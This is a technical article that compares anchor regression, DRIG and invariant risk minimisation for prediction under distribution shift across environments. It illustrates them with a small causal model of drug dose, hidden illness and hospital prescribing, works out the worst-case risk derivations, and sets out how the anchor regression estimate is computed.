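# Robustness to bounded shifts and full invariance across environments: anchor regression, DRIG and invariant risk minimisation compared

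## Environments, shifts and worst-case risk

Anchor regression, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are methods for fitting a predictor to data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. Standard fitting assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. These methods make the weaker assumption that differences among the training sources carry information about how future data may differ. Anchor regression and DRIG minimise the largest error over changes in the distribution up to a chosen strength. IRM looks for a single predictor that is the best one for every training source, with the aim that it stays the best for new sources, however much they differ from the old ones.

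Many groups train models on intensive care records to warn staff that a patient is about to deteriorate, and hospitals that contributed no records may then want to use them. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of such models and found that only 84 had tested the model at a hospital outside the training data. In those tests the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not) fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Some of the loss probably comes from overfitting to one cohort, so the figures show the size of the practical problem better than its cause.

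Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) show the causes more clearly in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with records of 400,000 patients. The hospitals use different monitoring hardware and software, and some prescribe certain drugs more readily or order laboratory tests more often. One database comes from a children's hospital, and another covers only patients with a suspected infection.

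Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, illustrate which differences between hospitals hurt a predictor. Their effect on blood pressure is physiological and should hold on any ward. Vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality, because doctors give the drugs to the sickest patients, but that association changes when a hospital prescribes by a different rule. A mortality model that uses the drugs as a sign of severe illness will overestimate the risk in a hospital that gives them early and often.

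### The worst-case problem

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution of covariates X and response Y, such as a hospital, an experimental batch, a country or a block of time. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments in the training data from a much larger collection that also includes unseen ones. For example, the training data might come from ten countries, while the larger collection contains every country in the world. The task is to use the training data to predict well across the larger collection.

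For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, the usual way to make "predict well" precise is

$$\min_b \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big].$$

The worst-case risk of a candidate $b$ is its largest expected squared error over the distributions $P$ in the set $\mathcal{P}$. The formula minimises this risk over $b$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is called the robustness set, and the resulting guarantee applies only to the distributions in it. The methods differ mainly in which distributions they include in $\mathcal{P}$.

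Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) show in *Anchor regression* how much the solution depends on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. It is ordinary least squares (OLS) if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, and the vector of causal coefficients if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution that outside interventions on the covariates of a linear causal model can produce.

Measurement error falls between these cases. Suppose the test covariates equal the training covariates plus independent, mean-zero errors $\xi_k$. The cross terms vanish, and the expected squared error grows by exactly $\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\, b_k^2$. If $\mathcal{P}$ allows each error a variance of up to $\gamma$, the worst case sets every variance to $\gamma$, and the min-max problem becomes least squares with a penalty of $\gamma \sum_k b_k^2$, which is ridge regression. The maximum over infinitely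 many distributions therefore equals the training error plus a penalty, which is easy to compute. Anchor regression and DRIG give the same kind of reduction for other sets of distributions, with other penalties.

### Hidden confounding in a small causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a small one that is worth working through by hand:

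$$H \leftarrow \varepsilon_H, \qquad X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The arrow means equality, with the causes on the right and the effect on the left. The three noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For example, $X$ could be the dose of a drug relative to the average, $Y$ a blood value that the dose raises, and $H$ the severity of the illness. $H$ is a hidden confounder because it affects both $X$ and $Y$ but nobody records it. The anchor variable $A$, an observed variable that affects the system without being affected by it, could be the hospital's prescribing habit.

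The causal coefficient of X is 1, because raising the dose by one unit from outside raises Y by one unit. The variance of X is $1+1+1=3$ and the covariance of X with Y is $3 + 2\cdot 1 = 5$, so the least-squares coefficient is $5/3 \approx 1.67$. Patients with a high dose tend to be sicker, and their illness also raises Y directly, so a regression on the dose alone includes that effect in the coefficient of X. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) gives the general formula: least squares converges to the causal coefficient plus $\mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the effect of H on Y. Here the extra term is $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = \tfrac23$, and it does not shrink with more data.

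The dose carries information about the illness, and 5/3 is the best coefficient for patients from the training hospitals. This coefficient fails when the dose changes for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients are.

A shift intervention models exactly that. It adds an amount to one variable from outside, and the change then spreads through the equations. Suppose a new hospital prescribes at level $t$, so that $X \leftarrow t + H + \varepsilon_X$ while the equation for Y stays as it was. The error of a predictor $bX$ is

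$$Y - bX = (1-b)\,t + (3-b)\,H + (1-b)\,\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The term in $t$ disappears only for $b=1$, so the causal coefficient has the same expected squared error at every prescribing level, while the error of the least-squares coefficient grows with $t^2$. But predicting with $b=1$ does not use the information the dose gives about the illness, so it is less accurate than least squares when $t$ is small.

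Whether the causal coefficient is stable depends on where the shift enters. Suppose that all hospitals prescribe alike but the new one admits sicker patients, so that $H \leftarrow h + \varepsilon_H$ and $X \leftarrow H + \varepsilon_X$. The error now contains $(3-b)\,h$, which is zero at $b=3$, and the causal coefficient picks up an extra squared error of $4h^2$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a shift in the hidden confounder, and the causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every strength of shift. So a claim that a predictor is invariant needs a statement of which variables the environments act on.

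### When one shift is larger than another

With one shifted variable, $t^2$ measures the strength of the shift. With several, the natural measure is the second-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ of the shift vector $v$, which holds the expected products of its components. To say that shifts stay "up to" some strength, one then needs a way to compare matrices, and the theorems for anchor regression and DRIG use the Loewner order:

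$$S \preceq T \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u^\top S\,u \le u^\top T\,u \ \text{ for every vector } u.$$

If $S=\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$, then $u^\top S u$ is the mean squared size of the shift along the direction $u$. So $S \preceq T$ means that this size is at most $u^\top T u$ in every direction $u$.

This is stricter than comparing diagonal entries. Let $T$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The shifts $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are within the bound, but $(2,1)$ is not, even though each of its components is within its own limit. Along $u=(1,1)$, its squared size is 9 and the bound is 5. Some pairs of matrices also can't be compared in this order, such as the diagonal matrices with entries $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$. This matters for DRIG, which needs one environment whose noise is smaller than that of all the others in this order.

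The positive semidefinite order suits the problem because the squared error of a linear predictor has the form $u^\top S u$. Write $Z=(X,Y)$ and $w=(-b,1)$. Then $Y - X^\top b = w^\top Z$, and the expected squared error is $w^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]\,w$. If $\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top] \preceq G$, the expected squared error of every linear predictor is therefore at most $w^\top G\, w$. If the robustness set contains a distribution with $\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top] = G$, that distribution is the worst case for every $b$, so there is no need to search the rest of the set. In a linear structural causal model, X and Y are linear functions of the noise and the shift, so a bound on the shift gives a bound on $\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]$.

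For anchor regression, the bound is $\gamma$ times the second-moment matrix of the shifts that the anchor variable produced in training, where $\gamma$ is the radius. In the small model, that matrix has a 1 in the position for X and zeros elsewhere, so the robustness set contains all shifts with $t^2 \le \gamma$ and no shift in Y or H. At $\gamma = 5$, it covers prescribing levels up to about 2.24 in either direction. At $\gamma = 1$, it covers levels up to 1, the range seen in training, and the solution is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. Ordinary regression is therefore already robust to shifts within the training range, but not beyond it.

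### Balls, mixtures and causal shifts

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the general field of min-max problems like the one above, commonly uses a ball, the set of all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, for some measure of distance between distributions. This approach needs only one training environment and no causal assumptions, and it can cover kinds of shift that no one thought to model. Its weakness is that the ball does not favour the directions in which shifts actually occur. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) points out that if the real shifts all run one way, a ball wide enough to include them also includes many distributions that will never occur, which makes the predictor too cautious, especially with many covariates. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) adds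 that a smaller ball may leave out the shifts that matter. In the hospital case, a ball that includes an unusual prescribing policy may also include distributions in which the drug itself works differently.

Group DRO uses the environments by minimising the error in the worst training group. This is the same as minimising the worst error over all mixtures of the groups, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors and so cannot exceed the largest. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts this with the ball, which describes uncertainty around a single environment and misses the structure of data from many sources.

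In the small model, the two training environments have $t=+1$ and $t=-1$, and the error depends on $t$ only through $t^2$, so both environments have equal error for every $b$. Group DRO therefore returns the least-squares coefficient, 5/3, and gives no protection to a hospital at $t=4$. Shen and colleagues point out more generally that group DRO has no parameter to set the size of the shifts it covers and cannot guard against shifts larger than those in training.

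Large neural networks pose a separate difficulty for group DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) found that a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no training loss in any group, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. Stronger regularisation or early stopping made group DRO effective again and raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

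A causal model gives a set of a different shape. The structural equations stay fixed while outside changes move the variables, and the training environments show the directions of these changes. The radius then scales up the observed shifts. With $\gamma = 9$, the set in the small model includes a hospital whose prescribing is three times as far from the average as any in training, but excludes one where the drug has a different effect on Y. The equations must be the same in every environment, and the theorems also require them to be linear. The set leaves out shifts in any direction along which the training environments never differed.

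### Two kinds of guarantee

Anchor regression and DRIG provide bounded-shift robustness, meaning that each finds the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over all shifts up to the radius $\gamma$. The error may grow for shifts beyond this radius, so the user has to choose how large a shift to protect against.

Full invariance requires some property of the predictor to be identical in all environments, whatever the size of the shift. Depending on the method, this property can be the distribution of Y given certain covariates, the optimality of the predictor (as in IRM), or the size of the error. An invariant predictor can be equally bad everywhere, so invariance alone does not make the error small. Invariance can also be checked only in the available environments, and extending it to new ones takes an assumption. The bounded-shift and invariance guarantees coincide in the limit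 as $\gamma$ grows without bound, where anchor regression in the small model reaches $b=1$, the coefficient whose error does not depend on the prescribing level.

Both build on an idea from 1943, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo saw that the relation between a response Y and its causes stays the same when outside changes act only on the causes. Bühlmann notes that hardly anyone considered the reverse inference, from stability to causes, until Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published invariant causal prediction in 2016. Their method tests which sets of covariates have a stable relation to Y across environments and reports as causes only the covariates that all such sets share.

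Anchor regression followed as a preprint in 2018 and a journal article in 2021. It dropped the requirement that environments not affect Y or the hidden confounders, and as a result no longer identified causes. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed IRM in 2019 and brought invariance into machine learning, where the covariates are often raw pixels and the stable features have to be learned first. DRIG, published as a preprint in 2023 and in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026, extends anchor regression to environments that differ in their variances as well as their means. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues built synthetic environments by reweighting a single dataset, for cases where no environment labels exist.

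## Deciding between bounded and unlimited protection

A larger radius γ protects a predictor against larger shifts but makes it less accurate when the shifts stay small. The size of this loss depends on the data. In the small model of drug dose and hidden illness, one can calculate the tradeoff by hand, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues use that model to argue that the causal coefficient is often a poor choice for prediction.

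### The error at every strength of shift

In the small model, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, and at a hospital that prescribes at level $t$ the prediction error of $bX$ is $(1-b)t + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$. The cross terms vanish on averaging, so the expected squared error is

$$R(b,t) = (1-b)^2t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

For a fixed $b$ this grows with $t^2$, so the worst shift with $t^2 \le \gamma$ is the one with $t^2 = \gamma$. Setting the derivative in $b$ to zero at that point gives $(b-1)\gamma + (b-3) + (b-1) = 0$, and therefore

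$$b^\gamma = \frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ the solution is 2, the slope of Y on X among patients at a single hospital. At $\gamma=1$ it is 1.67, the OLS coefficient. At $\gamma=5$ it is 1.29, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit it approaches the causal coefficient, 1.

The formula is easier to read with $u = b-1$, the amount by which a predictor exceeds the causal coefficient:

$$R = (t^2+2)\,u^2 - 4u + 5.$$

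The term $-4u$ is the reduction in error from treating a high dose as a sign of illness. The term $(t^2+2)u^2$ is the error that doing so adds, and it grows with the shift. The causal coefficient has $u=0$, so both terms are zero and its error is 5 at every hospital.

| Squared shift $t^2$ | $b=2$ (γ = 0) | $b=1.67$ (γ = 1, OLS) | $b=1.29$ (γ = 5) | $b=1$ (causal) | Lowest error of any $b$ at this $t^2$ |
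|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| 3.24 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 | 4.43 |
| 12 | 15.00 | 8.56 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| 20 | 23.00 | 12.11 | 5.65 | 5.00 | 4.82 |

The row for 3.24 is the case $t=1.8$, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot. At that shift the best coefficient is about 1.38, and every radius between 1 and roughly 18.7 gives a lower error than the coefficients 2, 1.67 and 1. So even if the causal coefficient is known exactly, a different coefficient predicts better at this shift.

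The predictor for $\gamma=5$ has an error of $4.02 + 0.082\,t^2$. Its guarantee covers shifts up to $t^2=5$, but it stays ahead of the causal coefficient until $t^2=12$, a prescribing level about three and a half times as far from the average as any in training. For a general radius the two errors are equal when $(t^2+2)u = 4$. Since $u = 2/(\gamma+2)$, that happens at

$$t^2 = 2\gamma + 2.$$

This formula is specific to the example, where X has a variance of 2 within a hospital and the training shifts have a mean square of 1. With one covariate, a within-hospital variance of $V$ and training shifts of mean square $s^2$, the same steps give $t^2 = 2\gamma s^2 + V$. With several covariates, the crossover also depends on the direction of the shift, so no single number describes it.

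### What unlimited protection costs

The lowest error at a given shift is $5 - 4/(t^2+2)$, so the causal coefficient's error is $4/(t^2+2)$ higher than that of a predictor with the right radius. This excess is 2 when there is no shift, 1.33 at the training level and 0.18 at $t^2=20$. If the illness raised Y by δ instead of by 2, the excess would be $\delta^2/(t^2+2)$. Without hidden confounding it would be zero, because every radius would give the same coefficient.

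Rothenhäusler and colleagues call causal coefficients conservative because much of their protection is against hospitals that nobody expects to encounter. In hospitals like the training ones, the causal coefficient has an error of 5, which is 36% higher than the OLS error of 3.67. The predictor for $\gamma=5$ has an error 12% higher than OLS in those hospitals.

Still, as long as the shifts are in X, overestimating them raises the error by at most 2 above the lowest possible, while underestimating them can raise it by any amount. Choosing $\gamma=1$ when $t^2=20$ gives an error 7.29 above the lowest possible, whereas choosing $\gamma=20$ when $t^2=1$ gives an error only 0.99 above it. This is a decent argument for a large radius when the size of future shifts is very uncertain.

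The choice also depends on how often large shifts occur. The error is linear in $t^2$, so the average error over many hospitals depends only on the mean of $t^2$. OLS has a lower average error than the $\gamma=5$ predictor if that mean is below 2.2, and the causal coefficient has the lowest of the three only if it is above 12. If most hospitals have $t^2=1$ and the rest have $t^2=20$, the $\gamma=5$ predictor has a lower average error than OLS once about 6% of hospitals are in the second group, while the causal coefficient has the lowest only once about 58% are. A user who must keep the error low at the worst hospital would instead compare the errors at $t^2=20$, which are 5.65 for the $\gamma=5$ predictor and 5 for the causal coefficient.

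The causal end of the range performs better in some settings. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* penalises the difference in risk between two environments. In one of its simulations (2026), where neither environment's shift was uniformly more variable than the other's, cross-validation chose a penalty weight of 30 and the results favoured the limiting causal solution. That weight is on a different scale from the radius of anchor regression, so the value of 30 does not carry over to that method.

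Full invariance can increase error under small shifts even without hidden confounding. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) models skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms as covariates and no hidden variable. Both causes and one symptom shift by $t$ in the new population, and the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. A regression on the causes alone has an error of 1 at every $t$. Adding the stable symptom reduces the error to 1/2 at every $t$, so the causal predictor is not the best invariant one. A regression on all four covariates has an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$, which is lower than that of the best invariant predictor up to $t^2=1.5$ and lower than that of the causes-only predictor up to $t^2=6$.

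Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant predictors often lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not determine which covariates are invariant, and even the right set may predict weakly in the population of interest. Researchers disagree about how much those benchmarks prove. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many of them contain only shifts that leave the spurious correlations intact, which favours ordinary training. Such benchmarks test only the top rows of the table.

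### Rare shifts in one direction

A larger radius increases protection along only one line when there is a single covariate, but with several covariates it increases protection in every direction in which the training environments differed, including those where future shifts will be small.

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two covariates. Neither affects Y, but both are correlated with it through hidden confounders. In 90% of the training data, the environments shift the first covariate by 1 in either direction. In the remaining 10%, they shift the second by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both, since $0.9\cdot 1 = 0.1\cdot 9$. Covering the rare shifts, whose square is 9, therefore requires a radius of at least 10. At that radius, the predictor also protects against shifts of size 3 in the first covariate, which never shifted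 by more than 1 in training.

Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 lowers the error in the rare environments from 3.17 to 2.74 but increases it in the common ones from 3.22 to 3.68. The causal coefficients, both zero here, give an error of 3 in the rare environments and 4 in the common ones, which is worse than $\gamma=10$ in both.

Londschien's method penalises the average of the squared mean residuals over the worst fraction α of the environments (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR), whereas anchor regression penalises their average over all environments. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the robustness set of Londschien's method contains all the training shifts but no shift of size 3 in the first covariate. Its errors are 2.45 in the rare environments and 3.45 in the common ones, both lower than those of anchor regression at $\gamma=10$. So when protection greatly increases the error in the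 common environments, the robustness set sometimes has the wrong shape, which is worth checking before giving up on the rare environments.

### When the hidden confounder shifts

Everything above assumes that hospitals differ in how they prescribe. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also consider hospitals that differ in how ill their patients are:

$$H = A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

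The causal coefficient of X is still 1. At a new hospital $H = t + \varepsilon_H$, and the expected squared error of $bX$ is

$$(3-b)^2(t^2+1) + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

With $m = 3-b$ this becomes $(t^2+2)m^2 - 4m + 5$, which is the formula from the first example with $m$ in place of $u$. The best choice for a radius γ is therefore $m = 2/(\gamma+2)$, and the table's columns for $\gamma = 0$, 1 and 5 also hold for this system. The coefficients $b$ are different, however. They rise from 2 at $\gamma=0$ through 2.33 and 2.71 towards 3, moving away from the causal coefficient. At $b = 3$ the error is 5 for every $t$.

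The causal coefficient has an error of $5 + 4t^2$, the highest of the four even at $t=0$. At $t^2=5$ its error is 25, compared with 4.43 for the $\gamma=5$ predictor and 5.44 for OLS.

At such a hospital the doses are higher because the patients are sicker, and a good prediction has to take this into account. This kind of shift is common in medicine. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) gives the examples of smoking and socioeconomic status, which affect both a patient's current health and later outcomes, may be missing from the records, and can vary between populations.

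Protection against shifts in X can make matters worse here. Take the predictors from the first example, fitted to hospitals that differ in prescribing, and use them at a hospital that prescribes normally and whose patients are sicker by $h$. The errors are:

- $3 + h^2$ for $b=2$
- $3.22 + 1.78h^2$ for OLS
- $4.02 + 2.94h^2$ for $\gamma=5$
- $5 + 4h^2$ for the causal coefficient

The ranking is the same at every $h$, and each increase in the radius raises the error. The argument for a large radius, that overestimating the shift adds at most 2 to the error, therefore fails if the confounder can shift but did not shift in the training data.

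No coefficient protects against a shift in Y itself. If the new hospital's laboratory reports every blood value $t$ units too high, the error of every predictor $bX$ grows by exactly $t^2$, because the dose carries no information about the fault. The best coefficient is still $b=2$, with error $3+t^2$, while the causal coefficient gives $5+t^2$. Anchor regression on hospitals that differ only in this way returns 2 at every radius. Its worst-case guarantee holds, but the worst-case error grows with γ.

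Zuo and Wang find a related effect in a model where Y has two causes and one of them, $C_1$, is missing from the data. The equations are $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, so X does not cause Y but is correlated with the missing cause. When both regressions are fitted to unshifted data and the mean of $C_1$ then moves by μ, the regression on $C_2$ alone has an error of $2 + \mu^2$, and the regression on $C_2$ and X has an error of $1.5 + \mu^2/4$. The advantage of including X therefore grows with the shift in the hidden cause. Adding noise of variance $s^2$ to X instead reduces that advantage, because the error of the regression on $C_2$ and X becomes $1.5 + s^2/4$, while the error of the regression on $C_2$ alone stays at 2. The two are equal at $s^2 = 2$, and beyond that including X increases the error. Zuo and Wang saw the same pattern in simulations with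 20 training environments for each type of shift.

### What the training data can and cannot settle

The training data from the two systems differ in how the hospital averages of dose and Y are related. A hospital whose average dose is one unit higher has an average Y that is one unit higher if hospitals differ in prescribing, and three units higher if they differ in illness. Anchor regression uses this relation, so its coefficients move towards 1 in the first system and towards 3 in the second without anyone having to specify which variable the hospitals act on.

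The data cannot show which coefficient is causal. Consider a third system with $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = 3X - 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, in which the drug has an effect of 3 and the hidden variable lowers Y. Given $A$, the mean of Y is $3A$, its variance is 11 and its covariance with X is 4, and all three are the same in the system with shifting illness. The observed variables therefore have the same distribution in both systems, although the causal coefficient is 3 in one and 1 in the other. The bounded guarantee is also the same in both, provided new hospitals differ from the old ones in the same way that the old ones differ from each other. The user has to judge whether this condition holds, and for the unlimited guarantee at $b=3$ it has to hold for shifts of any size.

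An infinite radius protects against shifts of any size, but only in the directions in which the anchors move the variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe an anchor that moves one covariate by one unit and the hidden confounder by two. However large γ becomes, the robustness set contains only shifts in which the two move in the ratio 1 to 2. A second anchor that moves the covariate alone would add the missing directions. But Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that never occur in the test data make the predictor too conservative.

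Data from the new hospital can remove much of the problem if the user knows what has shifted. In the first example, suppose the user has dose records from the new hospital but no outcomes, and computes the average dose $t$. If the shift is in prescribing policy, only deviations from that average are signs of illness, and the predictor $2X - t$ has an error of 3 at every $t$, lower than anything in the table for a shifted hospital. If the shift is in illness, the right formula is $2X + t$, and using $2X - t$ gives an error of $3 + 4t^2$. The doses have a normal distribution with mean $t$ and variance 2 in either case, so the user cannot work out which formula to use from any amount of unlabelled data. Zuo and Wang prove more generally, for their setting, that no summary of the covariates is enough when shifts in a hidden cause and in its proxy look the same but favour different sets of covariates.

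A few labelled outcomes from the new hospital can settle the choice between bounded and unlimited protection. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of labelled cases needed to choose between two candidate predictors grows like one over the gap in their errors, on top of a minimum that rises with the number of covariates. They also prove that with too few cases for the size of the gap, no procedure can reliably get the benefit of the better candidate. Large shifts produce large gaps, such as a difference in error of 20 between the two formulas at $t^2=5$, so the choice needs the fewest labelled cases when a wrong choice would add the most error.

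## Fitting anchor regression

In the small model, finding the best coefficient for a given radius required the structural equations and a derivative. With real data, those equations are unknown. Anchor regression finds the same coefficient from the training data alone by using the anchor variable A to split the residual into two parts.

Let $R_b = Y - X^\top b$ be the residual of a candidate $b$, with X and Y centred to mean zero over all the training data. Let $P_A R_b$ be the best linear prediction of that residual from A. If A is a hospital label, $P_A R_b$ is simply the average residual at the patient's hospital. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define the anchor regression coefficients as

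$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(R_b - P_A R_b)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A R_b)^2\big].$$

The first term is the mean square of the part of the residual that A does not explain, and the second is γ times the mean square of the part that A does explain. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the objective also equals $\mathbb{E}[R_b^2] + (\gamma-1)\,\mathbb{E}[(P_A R_b)^2]$. For γ above 1, this is least squares with a penalty on predictors that are systematically too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

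### The worst-case theorem

The guarantee rests on a linear structural causal model in which A adds to the variables from outside. With all the variables stacked in one column $(X,Y,H)$, the model is

$$(X,Y,H) = B\,(X,Y,H) + \varepsilon + MA.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the causal coefficients among the covariates, the response and the hidden confounders, and $M$ holds the direct effect of the anchor on each of them. The user never needs to know either matrix. In a test environment, some other shift $v$, independent of the noise ε, takes the place of $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of ε stay the same. For every $b$ and every γ, the theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is

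$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b - P_A R_b)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A R_b)^2\big] = \max_{v:\ \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,\preceq\,\gamma M\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

The proof takes a few lines. Solving the equations gives $(X,Y,H) = (I-B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA)$. The residual is a linear combination of X and Y, so it is also a linear combination of noise and shift, $R_b = w^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$, where $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$ but not on the environment. In a test environment the residual is $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of $v$, so the cross term vanishes:

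$$\mathbb{E}_v[R_b^2] = \mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + w^\top\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]w.$$

The bound on $v$ limits the last term to at most $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, and the shift $v=\sqrt\gamma\,MA$, with $A$ drawn as in training, attains this maximum. In the training data, $A$ explains the part $w^\top MA$ of the residual and leaves $w^\top\varepsilon$ unexplained. The worst-case error therefore equals the objective, term by term.

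The shift $\sqrt\gamma\,MA$ magnifies every shift in the training environments by $\sqrt\gamma$, and it is a worst case for every $b$. Anchor regression is therefore ordinary least squares in the population with these magnified shifts. The equation holds for every $b$, not just the minimiser, so a user can also calculate the worst-case error of a linear predictor fitted by another method.

### What the theorem assumes

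The theorem requires the same linear equations and the same noise distribution in every environment, so environments may differ only through amounts added to the variables. The anchor must be exogenous, meaning that nothing in the system influences it and it is independent of the noise. The matrix $I-B$ must be invertible, which is always true if the causal graph has no feedback loops.

The noise need not be normal, the covariates need not be causes of Y, and A need not be available for the new patients. The shift $v$ may be fixed or random, so the set includes a new hospital whose prescribing varies more from patient to patient, provided the mean square of $v$ stays within the bound.

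Among the directions in which A moved the system, the robustness set reaches further in some than in others. Take the earlier case of one anchor that adds 1 to a covariate and 2 to a hidden confounder and a second that adds 1 to the covariate alone, and let the two be uncorrelated with variance 1. The set then contains the shifts of size $x$ in the covariate and $h$ in the confounder for which

$$\left(x - \tfrac{h}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{h}{2}\right)^2 \le \gamma.$$

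Covering the shift $(1,2)$ requires a radius of 1, but covering $(1,-2)$ requires a radius of 5, although each variable moves by the same absolute amount in both. The covariate and the confounder tended to rise together in training, so a shift that moves them in opposite directions requires a larger radius.

### Instrumental variables and the ends of the path

At $\gamma=0$ only the first term remains, and the solution is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and A together, known as partialling out A. At $\gamma=1$ the solution is OLS. As γ grows without limit, the second term dominates, and the solution approaches coefficients whose residuals are uncorrelated with A.

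Economists call this last estimator two-stage least squares, the standard way to use an instrumental variable. An instrument affects X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. With a valid instrument for every covariate, only the causal coefficients leave residuals uncorrelated with A, so the estimator with infinite radius recovers them.

The finite radii also have a history in economics. Dividing the objective by γ and rearranging shows that its minimiser is

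$$b^\gamma = \big(X^\top(I-k\,Q)X\big)^{-1}X^\top(I-k\,Q)Y, \qquad k = 1-\tfrac1\gamma,$$

where $Q$ removes the part that A explains, and X and Y now stand for the data matrices. This is the k-class estimator of the 1950s. As Bühlmann and Ćevid explain, econometricians used it to reduce the large variance of two-stage least squares, so they started from the infinite end and moved back towards OLS. Anchor regression goes the other way, and for a different purpose.

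An invalid instrument affects Y or the hidden confounders directly. Suppose that in the small model of drug dose and hidden illness the hospital also adds $cA$ to the blood value, perhaps through its laboratory equipment. The causal coefficient is still 1, but the anchor regression coefficient becomes

$$b^\gamma = \frac{(1+c)\gamma+4}{\gamma+2},$$

which tends to $1+c$. Nothing in the data reveals $c$, so the causal coefficient is lost. The prediction guarantee survives, because the proof never uses which entries of $M$ are zero. At $b=1+c$ the error is the same at every hospital that shifts the dose and the blood value in the ratio 1 to $c$, as the training hospitals did.

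Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that if the solutions at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma\to\infty$ agree, every solution in between agrees with them. Under further conditions, the common solution is then the total causal effect of X on Y, and there is no hidden confounding. One of these conditions, faithfulness, rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. The formula above violates it at $c=1$, where the direct effect of the hospital cancels the confounding. The coefficient is then 2 for every $\gamma$, although the causal coefficient is 1 and the illness confounds the relation. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but a near-cancellation would look the same in a small sample.

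Sometimes no $b$ makes the residual uncorrelated with A. For example, ten hospitals give nine independent differences in means, and three coefficients usually can't remove them all. The worst-case error of every linear predictor then grows in proportion to γ once γ is large, and no linear predictor is invariant. The guarantee for bounded shifts still holds at each finite radius. With fewer anchors than covariates, many choices of $b$ usually remove the correlation, and as γ grows, anchor regression approaches the one with the lowest training error.

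### Computing the estimate

Let $\Pi_A = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ be the matrix that replaces a column of data with its linear prediction from A. The computation has four steps:

1. Centre every column of X and Y with its mean over the pooled training data.
2. Multiply both by $W_\gamma = I - (1-\sqrt\gamma)\,\Pi_A$.
3. Run least squares of the new Y on the new X. With many covariates, run the lasso, ridge regression or the elastic net instead.
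4. For a new patient, apply the coefficients to the original covariates, centred with the training means. The multiplication in step 2 is for fitting only.

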